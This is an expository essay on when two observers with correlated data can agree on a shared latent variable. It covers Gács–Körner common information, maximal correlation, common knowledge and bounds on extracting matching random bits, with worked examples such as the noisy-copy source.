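# When two agents with different observations can agree on a common latent variable

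## What does it mean for two observers to agree on a hidden variable without talking?

The theory of agreement without communication is about what two observers can report identically when they see different but related data. Suppose two cameras film a room from opposite corners, and a different person watches each feed. Both people will write that the lights are on, but they will not write the same colour for every pixel, and they may differ on the number of people in the room if a pillar blocks one view. Agreeing on measured quantities is harder. Suppose each camera measures the room's brightness with a small error, and the two people have agreed in advance to round to the nearest ten. Readings of 52.1 and 52.6 both round to 50, but 54.8 and 55.3 round to 50 and 60. Coarser rounding makes such mismatches rarer but the report less informative, and some risk remains unless the report is the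 same whatever the cameras show.

The brightness of the room is a latent variable because nobody observes it directly and both observers use it to explain what they see. Researchers in several fields have asked when two sets of data determine the same latent, largely without reading one another's work. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace the question to the statistician Harold Hotelling, who in 1936 looked for the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. In information theory, Gács and Körner asked in 1973 what two random variables have in common, counting only what can be computed from either one alone. Wyner asked in 1975 how much information a latent must carry to account for all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a related question about concepts: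 when are one agent's internal variables a function of another's? The agents may be people from different cultures, or a human and an AI system.

### Measuring what two observers share

In the usual notation Alice sees X and Bob sees Y. Their *joint distribution* gives the probability of every pair of observations. Say the room holds one ball, which is glossy green with probability 1/2, matte red with probability 1/4 and matte blue with probability 1/4. The green ball shows a glint in each camera with probability 1/2, independently. The joint distribution is then:

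| | Bob: green, glint | Bob: green, no glint | Bob: red | Bob: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: green, glint | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice: green, no glint | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice: red | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Alice: blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The probabilities come from a worked example that uses digits instead of balls, in *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for the dit software library. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives general definitions of the quantities that follow.

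*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Alice's picture takes four values with probability 1/4 each, so H(X) = 2 bits. The entropy of the ball's colour is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Half the time, Bob sees red or blue and can be certain of Alice's picture. The other half, he sees green, and Alice is equally likely to have a glint or not. So H(X|Y) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits.

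*Mutual information* is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Swapping Alice and Bob gives the same value.

X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a latent Λ if, for someone who already knows Λ, learning one doesn't help predict the other. This holds exactly when I(X;Y|Λ), the average mutual information between X and Y at a fixed value of Λ, is zero. Suppose Λ is the ball's colour. When the ball is green, all four combinations of glint and no glint are equally likely, so Alice's glint doesn't help predict Bob's, and the colour accounts for all 1.5 bits that X and Y share. If a single flickering lamp had caused both glints, so that they always appeared together, the colour would have left I(X;Y|Λ) = 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits unexplained.

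*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is 1/2 × log₂(2/3) + 1/2 × log₂ 2 ≈ 0.21 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen. Mutual information is a special case: the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the one that would hold if they were independent. If they were independent, every cell of the table above would contain 1/16, so the divergence is 4 × 1/8 × log₂ 2 + 2 × 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits, the same value as before.

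### The noisy-copy source

The ball is an easy case because both cameras see its colour without error. The standard example of imperfect data is the noisy-copy source, known in the literature as the doubly symmetric binary source. X is a fair coin flip, and Y is a copy of X that noise flips with probability q. Each matching pair (0,0 or 1,1) has probability (1 − q)/2, and each mismatched pair has probability q/2. Some papers, such as *When Majority Fails* (Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2026), instead describe the source by its correlation, 1 − 2q.

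Y by itself is a fair coin, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Someone who knows X is unsure only whether the noise flipped the bit, so H(Y|X) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, written h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The mutual information is therefore I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − h(q). For q = 0.01, h(q) is about 0.081 and the mutual information is about 0.919 bits. For q = 0.1, they are about 0.469 and 0.531, so an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the shared information.

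Mutual information measures how much Bob's record helps in guessing Alice's. It does not guarantee that each of them can write down that many bits and have the two lists match. For example, if Alice and Bob receive a hundred independent flips from the source with q = 0.01, they share about 92 bits of mutual information. But if each writes down what they saw, the two records are identical with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

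### Extraction, translation and recovery

Three different problems go by the description of finding what two sets of data share, and they start from different things.

| | Extraction | Translation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | The joint distribution of X and Y | That both agents' models give X and Y the same joint distribution | Paired samples, and assumptions about how they arose |
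| Access to data | Alice has X, Bob has Y | Each agent models both X and Y | The learner has both X and Y |
| Settled in advance | The rule each agent applies | How the data divide into X and Y | The training objective and the class of functions |
| Requirement | The two outputs match | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's | The learned variable is the true latent, up to a stated ambiguity |

dit describes *extraction* as a game. The players study the joint distribution and then go into isolation. In each round every player learns only their own symbol, and all of them must write the same thing on a piece of paper. They want the entropy of what they write to be as high as possible. With the ball, Alice and Bob both write the colour and earn 1.5 bits; the glints are useless to them, since neither can tell whether the other saw one. Information theorists call the most informative report of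 this kind the common part of X and Y.

Other versions of the game tolerate some mismatches. Kamath and colleagues give each player a long sequence of draws and ask for a single fair bit, chosen to maximise the probability that the two bits agree. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, ask for k bits from the noisy-copy source. They are motivated by a hardware problem. Small manufacturing differences give every circuit a kind of fingerprint that could serve as an identity number, but two readings of the same circuit differ slightly. Alice and Bob each hold one of the two readings. In Mossel and O'Donnell (2005), *Coin flipping from a cosmic source*, several parties receive the same broadcast of random bits, each with its own errors, and try to produce the same coin flip.

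The players may not talk once the data have arrived, but beforehand they may agree on any rules they like. In Bogdanov and Mossel's scheme, they agree on a list of 2ᵏ strings, and each later reports the position on the list of the string closest to their own data. The proof uses a random list, but the players can use a fixed one, because some particular list must do at least as well as random lists do on average.

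*Shared randomness* means random bits that both players hold in advance and that are independent of the data. If the players could output those bits, their outputs would match perfectly and have as much entropy as anyone wanted, but would be unrelated to the data. Bogdanov and Mossel therefore make each output a function of that player's data alone. The players are trying to produce matching bits because such bits are useful. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019) explains that perfectly shared random bits let distant parties send each other messages securely, or compare two long strings while exchanging very few bits.

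In *translation*, neither agent has to output anything. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that Alice and Bob have each learned a model of X and Y, two parts of the world that both can predict, and that the two models assign the same probabilities to everything observable. The models' latents may still differ, as they can for the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1. Alice may posit a hidden fair bit of which X and Y are both noisy copies, each with an error rate of about 0.053. This construction, given by Yu and Tan, reproduces the source exactly, because two such copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 ≈ 0.1. Bob may instead treat X itself as the latent from which Y derives. No amount of data on X and Y could show that either of them is wrong. But Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's, because knowing his still leaves h(0.053), or about 0.3 bits, of uncertainty about hers.

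Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories with identical testable predictions can have quite different internal structures. They ask which latents Alice can choose so that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has, as long as his makes X and Y conditionally independent. They call a latent that meets the resulting conditions a natural latent. The set-up assumes a lot, since both agents must make the same predictions and divide the world into X and Y in the same way.

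*Recovery* drops the assumption that anyone knows the joint distribution. A learner must find the latent from paired recordings. In Karakasis and Saad's example, two mobile-phone masts both receive faint signals from users on the boundary between their cells, along with much stronger signals that reach only one mast. Neither recording comes with a label for which part is common. The common part may also be the weakest, in which case a method that keeps only the strongest signals discards it. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study images paired with altered copies, such as ones with a different crop or shifted colours. They assume that the alteration preserves some latents, the content, but may change others, the style, and they prove conditions under which a learner finds the content up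 to an invertible relabelling. A guarantee that the data distribution determines the latent, apart from a stated ambiguity, is called an identifiability result.

Karakasis and Saad observe that the information-theoretic quantities of the 1970s measure how many bits two views have in common but don't identify the common factor. This doesn't matter to someone who wants identical random bits, since any matching bits will do. But identifying the common factor is most of the problem for someone trying to pick out a phone user's signal.

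### Constant answers and other empty agreement

If Alice and Bob both write 0 in every round, their outputs always match under any joint distribution of X and Y, even if X and Y are independent. *The impossibility of non-signaling privacy amplification* (2009), a cryptography paper, has the same problem with a bound that depends on the correlation between two output bits. If Alice maps everything to zero, the correlation can reach 1, and the bound becomes trivial.

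A constant latent is a degenerate solution to both translation and recovery. It always translates, because it is a function of every latent Bob could have. Wentworth and Lorell exclude it by requiring Alice's latent, like Bob's, to make X and Y conditionally independent. On the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, a constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of mutual information, so it fails that test. In recovery, von Kügelgen and colleagues note that an encoder trained only to give two views of an image similar representations can succeed by sending every image to the same point, a failure called collapse. Contrastive learning, a common remedy, also trains the encoder to keep the representations of different images apart, which a constant encoder cannot do.

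Even when constant outputs are excluded, two observers with independent data can agree almost all the time. Suppose Alice and Bob each write 1 when they see a pattern that appears one time in a thousand, and 0 otherwise. They agree 99.8% of the time, but each output has only about 0.011 bits of entropy. This is why Kamath and colleagues require fair bits, and Yu and Tan constrain how often each player may output a 1.

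With longer outputs, players with independent data can often agree even when high entropy is required, if some mismatches are allowed. Each player can write 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random string of 100 bits. Each output then has an entropy of about 10.5 bits, and the two match at least 81% of the time. Bogdanov and Mossel prevent this by measuring outputs with *min-entropy*, which is at least t bits only when no single value has a probability above 2⁻ᵗ. Each output in this example has a min-entropy of about 0.15 bits.

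Recovery can also fail because the learner sees only a finite sample. Given a thousand recorded pairs of images with no repeats, a sufficiently flexible pair of encoders could label both images in the first pair 1, both images in the second pair 2, and so on. The labels would carry almost ten bits and match on every recorded pair, even if the two cameras were filming different rooms. Karakasis and Saad make the general point that rich enough transformations can produce agreement by themselves, so a high correlation between two learned representations does not establish that the views have anything in common.

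## When can two observers compute exactly the same thing from different data?

In the strictest version of extraction, Alice's output must match Bob's every time. The outputs they can achieve depend only on which pairs of observations are possible, and they can find them by drawing a graph. They write the values of X in one column and the values of Y in another, and draw a line between a value of X and a value of Y whenever the two can occur together, however rarely. The graph divides into one or more *connected components*, which are groups of values where you can get from any value to any other by following lines. Alice and Bob number the components in advance. Alice then reports the number of the component that contains her x, and Bob reports the number of the one that contains his y. Their reports always match, because a line joins any x and y that occur together.

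In the coloured ball example, a line connects each of Alice's two green pictures to each of Bob's two, so these four pictures form one component. The two red pictures form another, and the two blue pictures form a third. The component number identifies the ball's colour.

No other rule that makes Alice and Bob always agree is more informative than reporting the component number. Suppose Alice applies a function f and Bob a function g, and f(x) = g(y) for every pair that can occur. If lines join y to both x and x′, then f(x) = g(y) = f(x′), so Alice's output is the same for x and x′. Repeating this step along a path of lines shows that the output is constant within a component. The component number therefore determines the output, so the output's entropy cannot exceed that of the component number. Any equally informative output is a renumbering of the components.

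The component label is thus the common part of X and Y. If the components have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the label's entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is called the *Gács–Körner common information*. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon, who defined a "common" variable of the same kind almost two decades before Gács and Körner's paper.

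The graph also shows why rounding a room's brightness doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose each camera gives a whole number at most one unit from the truth. A reading of 52 on Alice's camera can occur with 53 on Bob's, which can occur with 54 on Alice's, and so on up the scale. All the readings therefore belong to one component, so only a constant report is certain to match, whatever rounding rule the observers use.

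### The effect of one rare cell

Suppose X and Y each take the values 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The graph has two components, each with probability 1/2, so the common part is one fair bit. The mutual information is also one bit.

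If the cell X = 2, Y = 3 now has a probability of 0.01, and each of the eight occupied cells shrinks from 0.125 to 0.12375 to make room, a line joins the two components. Any rule whose outputs always match must then give the same output for every observation, so the Gács–Körner common information falls from one bit to zero. But the mutual information is still about 0.95 bits, and if Alice and Bob keep reporting the old block numbers, they match 99% of the time.

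The size of the new probability makes no difference. In a similar example of Banerjee's, the common information is one bit if the probability of crossing between blocks is zero, and zero bits if it is positive. This makes the common part hard to estimate from data. Someone who drew 300 pairs from the altered table would have about a 5% chance of never seeing the joining cell, and would then find a common part that does not exist. The chance would be higher if the cell were rarer.

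Wyner thought a quantity that depends only on the zeros in the table could not be the right measure of common information, and proposed his own. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript they wrote in 1974, admit that the 1973 result may look unsatisfactory at first. But they object to Wyner's measure because it can exceed the mutual information, and they doubt that there is one right notion, because each depends on who encodes the data and who decodes them. For exact agreement, though, the graph argument shows that only the zeros matter.

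### Longer data and occasional errors

The requirement that outputs match on every draw can be relaxed. Engineers send messages reliably over noisy lines by coding long blocks at once and accepting a tiny chance of failure, and Alice and Bob can try something similar. Alice sees n independent draws of X, written Xⁿ, and Bob sees the corresponding draws of Y, written Yⁿ. Each applies a function to the whole string. Their outputs may differ, provided that the probability of a mismatch shrinks to zero as n grows. The *rate* is the entropy of the output divided by n.

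Gács and Körner proved in *Common information is far less than mutual information* (1973) that this freedom does not increase the highest achievable rate, which is still the entropy of the common part of a single pair. Alice and Bob can reach this rate without errors by reporting the component label of each draw in turn. If the only common part of a single pair is a constant, the highest rate is zero.

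The hard half of the theorem is that no scheme does better. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, starts from three quantities that one can compute for any variable Λ:

- I(Λ;X|Y), which is how much Alice's data add about Λ for someone who already has Bob's;
- I(Λ;Y|X), which is how much Bob's data add for someone who has Alice's;
- I(X;Y|Λ), the dependence between X and Y that Λ leaves unexplained.

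Suppose Alice and Bob could extract matching outputs at a rate of C bits per draw, and let Λ be Alice's output. Either string nearly determines Λ, so the first two quantities are close to zero per draw. Λ also accounts for about C bits of dependence per draw, so the third quantity is at most about I(X;Y) − C per draw. Csirmaz shows that some variable defined on a single draw makes all three quantities no larger than the long-string variable's per-draw values. Letting the errors shrink to zero gives a single-draw Λ for which the first two quantities are exactly zero and the third is at most I(X;Y) − C.

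If the first two quantities are zero, the probabilities of Λ's values given x alone, given y alone and given both are identical for every pair that can occur. These probabilities are therefore the same at both ends of every line in the graph, and so throughout each component. Λ may contain some extra randomness, but it carries no information about X and Y beyond which component they are in. The dependence it accounts for is therefore at most the entropy of the component label, and so is C, which completes the proof. Ahlswede and Körner used the same step to show that a variable meeting the first two conditions, even a partly random one, never carries more information about the data than the common part does.

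Yu and Tan interpret the Gács–Körner common information as a capacity, which helps to explain why the analogy with noisy lines fails. If Alice could choose the bits of X and send them to Bob through the noise of the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, an error-correcting code would let her send up to 0.53 bits per flip reliably. Such a code uses only a tiny fraction of the strings, spaced far enough apart for Bob to tell which one she sent. Yu and Tan prove that if the strings Alice sends must have exactly the distribution of independent draws of X, the capacity drops to the Gács–Körner common information, which is zero for this source. Every string must then be equally likely, so there are no gaps between codewords. Alice faces the same difficulty in extraction, where she does not choose her data.

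The condition that errors vanish matters because allowing a fixed 1% chance of a mismatch would let Alice and Bob achieve a positive rate even on the noisy-copy source, using the mostly-zero outputs that Bogdanov and Mossel rule out. Each could output their whole string if it starts with eight 1s, and 0 otherwise. Their outputs would match more than 99% of the time, yet the output's entropy would be at least (n − 8)/256 bits. Gács and Körner's original formulation excludes such schemes by requiring the outputs to be close to uniform. Yu and Tan explain that, under that formulation, the highest rate is the same for any fixed probability of error below one.

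### When common information equals mutual information

Let U be the component label. Since U is a function of X and also of Y, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = H(U) + I(X;Y|U).

The first part is the Gács–Körner common information. The second is the dependence that remains within components, which Alice and Bob cannot turn into matching outputs. Gács–Körner common information therefore equals mutual information exactly when X and Y are independent within every component. In the table, each block must then be a full rectangle with no zeros, and its rows must be proportional to one another. Yu and Tan show that Wyner common information, the least information a latent must carry to make X and Y independent given it, also equals mutual information in exactly this case.

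The ball meets the condition because the glints are independent when the ball is green, so the entropy of the common part and the mutual information are both 1.5 bits. If the two glints instead agree 90% of the time, all four combinations of glint and no glint can still occur. The common part is therefore still the colour, with 1.5 bits, but the mutual information rises to about 1.77 bits. If the glints always agree, the green component splits in two. Alice and Bob can then report the glint as well as the colour, and both quantities rise to 2 bits.

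### Why longer data do not yield even one shared bit

The Gács–Körner theorem is about rates, so it leaves open whether Alice and Bob could extract one matching bit from a million draws. The rate would be almost zero, but one bit is enough for some purposes. Hans Witsenhausen ruled out this possibility in 1975.

Mutual information is no use for proving this, as Beigi and Gohari (2015), in *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization*, explain. Processing data separately cannot increase their mutual information, so Alice and Bob cannot share a perfectly matching fair bit unless their data have at least one bit of mutual information. But mutual information adds up over independent draws. On the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, two draws already have 1.06 bits, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Witsenhausen needed a measure of dependence that also cannot increase under processing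 but does not add up. He used *maximal correlation*, the largest correlation obtainable between a function of X and a function of Y:

ρ(X,Y) = max E[f(X)g(Y)],

where E denotes an average and the maximum runs over functions f and g with mean 0 and variance 1. For infinitely many possible values there may be no largest correlation, only a least upper bound, which then takes its place.

Maximal correlation is zero only if X and Y are independent, whereas ordinary correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. For example, if (X, Y) is a point chosen uniformly from a disc centred at the origin, the ordinary correlation of X and Y is zero, although a large |X| forces |Y| to be small. Their maximal correlation is 1/3, by a formula given in *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024), and X² and −Y² attain it.

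When X and Y have finitely many values, their maximal correlation is 1 exactly when the graph has more than one component. If E[f(X)g(Y)] = 1, the average of (f(X) − g(Y))² is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so f(X) and g(Y) are always equal but not constant, which requires more than one component. Conversely, if there are at least two components, Alice and Bob can pick one and each compute a bit for whether their observation is in it, and their bits will always match.

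Crucially, maximal correlation does not grow over independent repetitions. Given two independent pairs, (X, Y) with maximal correlation ρ and (X′, Y′) with maximal correlation ρ′, Alice may use any function f(X, X′) and Bob any function g(Y, Y′), again both with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Split f into its average given X, which depends on X alone, and a remainder. The variances of the two parts add to 1; call them a² and 1 − a². Split g in the same way using Y, with variances b² and 1 − b².
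2. The average part of f is uncorrelated with the remainder of g, and the average part of g with the remainder of f, because the second pair is independent of the first. So E[fg] is the covariance of the two averages plus the covariance of the two remainders.
3. The averages are functions of X and Y, so their covariance is at most ρab.
4. Once X and Y are fixed, the remainders are functions of X′ and Y′ with mean zero. Their covariance is at most ρ′ times the product of their standard deviations. Averaging over X and Y with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives at most ρ′√(1 − a²)√(1 − b²).
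5. The sum is at most the larger of ρ and ρ′, multiplied by ab + √(1 − a²)√(1 − b²). That last factor is never more than 1.

The maximal correlation of the combined data is therefore the larger of ρ and ρ′. It cannot be smaller, since Alice and Bob can ignore one of the pairs. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* credits this identity to Csáki and Fischer in 1963 and also cites Witsenhausen's paper. Adding one pair at a time extends the identity to any number of draws, so a million draws have the same maximal correlation as one.

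The cap on agreement follows in two lines. Let Alice and Bob each output a fair bit, written as +1 or −1 so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The product of the bits is +1 when they match and −1 when they do not, so its average is 2 Pr(match) − 1. That average is a correlation between a function of Alice's data and a function of Bob's, so it is at most ρ, and

Pr(match) ≤ (1 + ρ)/2.

For the noisy-copy source, the only mean-0, variance-1 functions of a fair coin flip are the flip written as ±1 and its negative. The maximal correlation is thus (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q when q is at most 1/2, and the cap is 1 − q. Alice and Bob reach it by each reporting their first flip. With q = 0.01 they match 99% of the time, and no scheme for producing a fair bit does better, however long the strings or complex the functions. Averaging over many flips does not help, because each flip is a fresh draw and not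 a repeated measurement of a fixed quantity.

The altered 4×4 table has a maximal correlation of about 0.981, so the cap on agreement is about 99.05%. The old block numbers, which are almost exactly fair bits, already match 99% of the time. Joining the blocks removed the common part but only slightly reduced how often the two observers can agree.

Unfair bits can match more often. If each bit is 1 with probability p, the same calculation gives a mismatch probability of at least 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1, as for a bit that marks a rare pattern. But if ρ is below 1, the mismatch probability can approach zero only if the outputs become almost constant. The bound also applies to outputs with more than two values. When no value has a probability above 1/2, Alice and Bob can merge the values into two groups, each with a probability of at least 1/4, and report the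 group as a bit. If their bits differ, their original outputs must also differ.

Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, are a common model for measurements with error. If a Gaussian pair has an ordinary correlation of r, its maximal correlation is |r|, so the cap is (1 + |r|)/2. This cap is attainable only when r is 0 or ±1. The readings themselves achieve the maximal correlation, but they take a continuous range of values, and reducing them to one bit loses some of the correlation. Christer Borell proved in 1985 that the best rule is to report whether a reading is above or below its average. *Vector-valued noise stability*, a presentation on generalisations of the result, gives it for negatively correlated data, where the aim is to disagree as often as possible; reversing the sign of Bob's data turns this into the problem of agreeing. For positive r, the rule gives a match with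 probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At r = 0.9 that is about 86%, compared with a cap of 95%. The theorem allows functions of any number of readings, but the optimal rule uses only the first.

### Common knowledge

Economists arrived at the component label by asking what people know about one another's knowledge. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) calls an event common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

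Alice cannot distinguish pairs (x, y) with the same x, so her information divides the pairs that can occur into groups, one for each x. Such a division is a *partition*. Bob's partition has one group for each y. One partition is coarser than another if it can be made by merging the other's groups. A partition coarser than both Alice's and Bob's must keep together any two pairs that share an x or a y, and therefore any pairs connected by a chain of such steps. The finest partition that does this has one group for each component of the graph.

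The same connections determine what Alice and Bob know about each other's knowledge. Alice knows an event has happened if it holds for every y that can occur with her x. She knows that Bob knows it if it also holds for every x′ that can occur with any of those y's. Each further level of knowledge extends the walk by one step, so an event is common knowledge only if it holds throughout the component.

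In the original 4×4 table, if X = 1 and Y = 1, it is common knowledge that both values are in the first block. In the altered table, Alice and Bob both still know this, and Alice knows that Bob knows it. But Bob thinks Alice may have seen X = 2, in which case she could not rule out Y = 3. So he does not know that she knows, and this is not common knowledge.

Aumann used the idea to prove his agreement theorem. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and then receive different information. If their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The graph gives a short proof. If Alice's probability is common knowledge, it has the same value, say a, for every x in the component. The probability of the event given the component is an average of Alice's probabilities over those x's, so it is also a. By the same reasoning it equals Bob's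 probability b, so a = b. They would have reached the same probability from the common part alone.

The theorem assumes that two probabilities are already common knowledge, for example because Alice and Bob have taken turns announcing them until neither changed, and concludes that they are equal. In extraction, by contrast, Alice and Bob choose what to report without exchanging announcements. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet study a converse question. Given an event and what each person can observe, they ask whether there is a shared prior under which it can be common knowledge that the two people's probabilities are equal. The answer depends on whether it can be common knowledge that neither person can tell if the event occurred. This must hold on some non-empty, finite set of possibilities, and remain true once that set itself becomes common knowledge.

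A shared prior alone does not make two people's probabilities equal. In the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, Alice's probability that X = 1 is always 0 or 1, while Bob's is 0.1 or 0.9, so they never agree. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires both probabilities to be common knowledge. Neither probability is common knowledge here, because all four pairs of values belong to one component and both probabilities vary within it.

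## How often can they agree when their data are only correlated?

On the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, no rule gives Alice and Bob matching fair bits more than 90% of the time. Most uses need more than one bit; a circuit's identity number, for example, might have a hundred bits, all of which must match. Information theorists call the task of making random outputs match as often as possible *non-interactive correlation distillation*.

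The simplest way to get k bits is for both players to output their first k flips. These all match with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.1 and k = 100, that is about 0.000027, or once in 38,000 attempts. On average 90 of the 100 bits match, and no rule raises this average, because the 90% cap applies to each bit. But Alice and Bob need all the bits to match, so it would help if the mismatches fell in the same rounds. If all 100 bits mismatched in one round out of ten, and none did in the other nine, the average would still be 90, but the outputs would match 90% of the time.

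Bogdanov and Mossel proved that the players cannot bunch their mismatches nearly that much. When each output is equally likely to be any string of k bits,

Pr(match) ≤ 2^(−kq/(1 − q)).

For k = 100 and q = 0.1, the bound is about 0.00045, or once in 2,200 attempts. That is 17 times the rate for copying, but still too low to be useful in practice. For k = 10, copying gives 35% and the bound is 46%. The gap looks smaller when measured in bits. At q = 0.1, a rule that matches as often as copying can produce at most 1.37 times as many bits, and this factor never exceeds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, however small the noise.

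### Hypercontractivity

The proof turns a question about rules into one about sets. For each possible output, let A be the set of strings for which Alice writes it. If there are k output bits, A has probability 2⁻ᵏ. We can assume Bob uses the same rule, because the proof shows that different rules cannot beat the bound either. If Alice's string is in A, the outputs match exactly when Bob's noisy copy is also in A. So Alice and Bob want sets whose strings are as likely as possible to stay in the set after noise is applied.

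Maximal correlation settles the one-bit case, but the bound it gives here is too weak. For a set of probability a, it shows only that the copy of a point in the set stays in the set with probability at most a + (1 − 2q)(1 − a). At q = 0.1 this bound never falls below 0.8, however small the set. The copy leaves small sets much more often than the bound implies, and hypercontractivity measures how much more often.

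Suppose Alice estimates g, a function of Bob's data, by averaging over what Bob might have seen. Her estimate is flatter than g because averaging lowers the peaks. Mathematicians measure peaks with *norms*. The norm ‖g‖ₚ is the p-th root of the average of |g|ᵖ, and a higher p gives more weight to the largest values. If g is 1 on a set of probability a and 0 elsewhere, then ‖g‖ₚ = a^(1/p). If a = 1/1024, the norm is 1/1024 at p = 1 and 1/32 at p = 2.

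For any p of at least 1, the estimate's norm is never larger than the norm of g. Hypercontractivity is the stronger property that this remains true even with a higher exponent on the estimate's side:

‖E[g(Y)|X]‖ₚ ≤ ‖g‖ᵣ for some r smaller than p.

Aline Bonami and William Beckner independently proved in the 1970s that the inequality holds for the noisy-copy source whenever r − 1 is at least (1 − 2q)²(p − 1). As with maximal correlation, if the inequality holds for one draw, it also holds for any number of draws. Bogdanov and Mossel's bound then follows in four steps.

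1. Imagine a hidden string Z halfway between the players, so that X and Y are independent noisy copies of it. Each flip of Z has a correlation of √(1 − 2q) with the corresponding flip of X, and the same with Y.
2. Let v(Z) be the probability that a noisy copy of Z falls in A. Given Z, the two copies fall in A independently, so both do so with an overall probability of E[v(Z)²], which is ‖v‖₂ squared.
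3. The function v is an estimate, based on Z, of whether a copy is in A. The squared correlation is now 1 − 2q, so with p = 2 the inequality allows r = 2 − 2q. Hence ‖v‖₂ ≤ a^(1/(2 − 2q)), and X and Y are both in A with probability at most a^(1/(1 − q)).
4. Dividing by a, the probability that X is in A, shows that Y stays in A with probability at most a^(q/(1 − q)). Setting a = 2⁻ᵏ gives the bound.

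At q = 0.1, the fraction of its members that a set can keep is therefore at most the ninth root of the set's probability. For a set of probability one half, this limit is 93%, which is weaker than the 90% limit from maximal correlation. But for a set of probability one in a million, it is 22%, compared with 80% from maximal correlation.

### A strategy that nearly meets the bound

When the players copy, A contains the strings that begin with k particular flips, and a string stays in A only if all k survive. Alice and Bob can instead choose A to be a *Hamming ball*, the set of strings that agree with a reference string in unusually many places. No particular flip has to survive then, because a change in one place can make up for a change in another.

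For k = 100, a ball of the right size contains the strings that agree with the centre in at least 11.5 standard deviations more places than average. Noise at q = 0.1 shrinks this excess by a fifth, to 9.2, and adds random scatter of 0.6. A string on the edge of the ball stays inside only if the scatter makes up the missing 2.3. The probability of this is about 0.00006, already more than twice the probability for copying. For large k, the same calculation gives roughly 2^(−kq/(1 − q)), which matches the upper bound.

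The players need 2ᵏ such balls, one for each output. The centres form an error-correcting code, which is the list that the players agree on in advance, and each player reports the nearest codeword. Bogdanov and Mossel pick a code whose codewords all have regions of the same shape, so that every output is equally likely. Balls do not fit together without gaps and overlaps, however, and their guarantee is weaker than the bound:

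Pr(match) ≥ 0.003 (kq)^(−1/2) 2^(−kq/(1 − q)),

provided that k is at least 10 + 2(1 − q)/q and the strings are long enough.

At q = 0.1 and k = 100, this guarantees agreement with probability only about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than copying. The guarantee overtakes copying at about 263 bits, when either method succeeds roughly once in a trillion attempts. The constant 0.003 is pessimistic, and using an intermediate step of the proof instead lowers the crossover to about 155 bits. Even so, the code has an advantage only for outputs so long that they almost never match. Bogdanov and Mossel point out that an engineer reading circuit fingerprints can more easily let the receiver accept identity numbers that are merely close.

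### Other kinds of data

*On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* (Chan, Mossel and Neeman, 2012) replaces coin flips with symbols from a larger alphabet. Each of Bob's symbols is a copy of Alice's with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise a fresh random symbol. With two symbols, this is the noisy-copy source with q = ε/2, since a fresh symbol differs from Alice's half the time.

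Larger alphabets make agreement much more likely. With ε = 0.2 and 1,024 symbols, each symbol carries ten bits, so ten symbols make a hundred-bit output. If both agents copy their symbols, their outputs match about 11% of the time, compared with 0.0027% for a hundred separate flips at the same ε. Here the noise itself clusters the mismatches, because it corrupts all ten bits of a symbol together.

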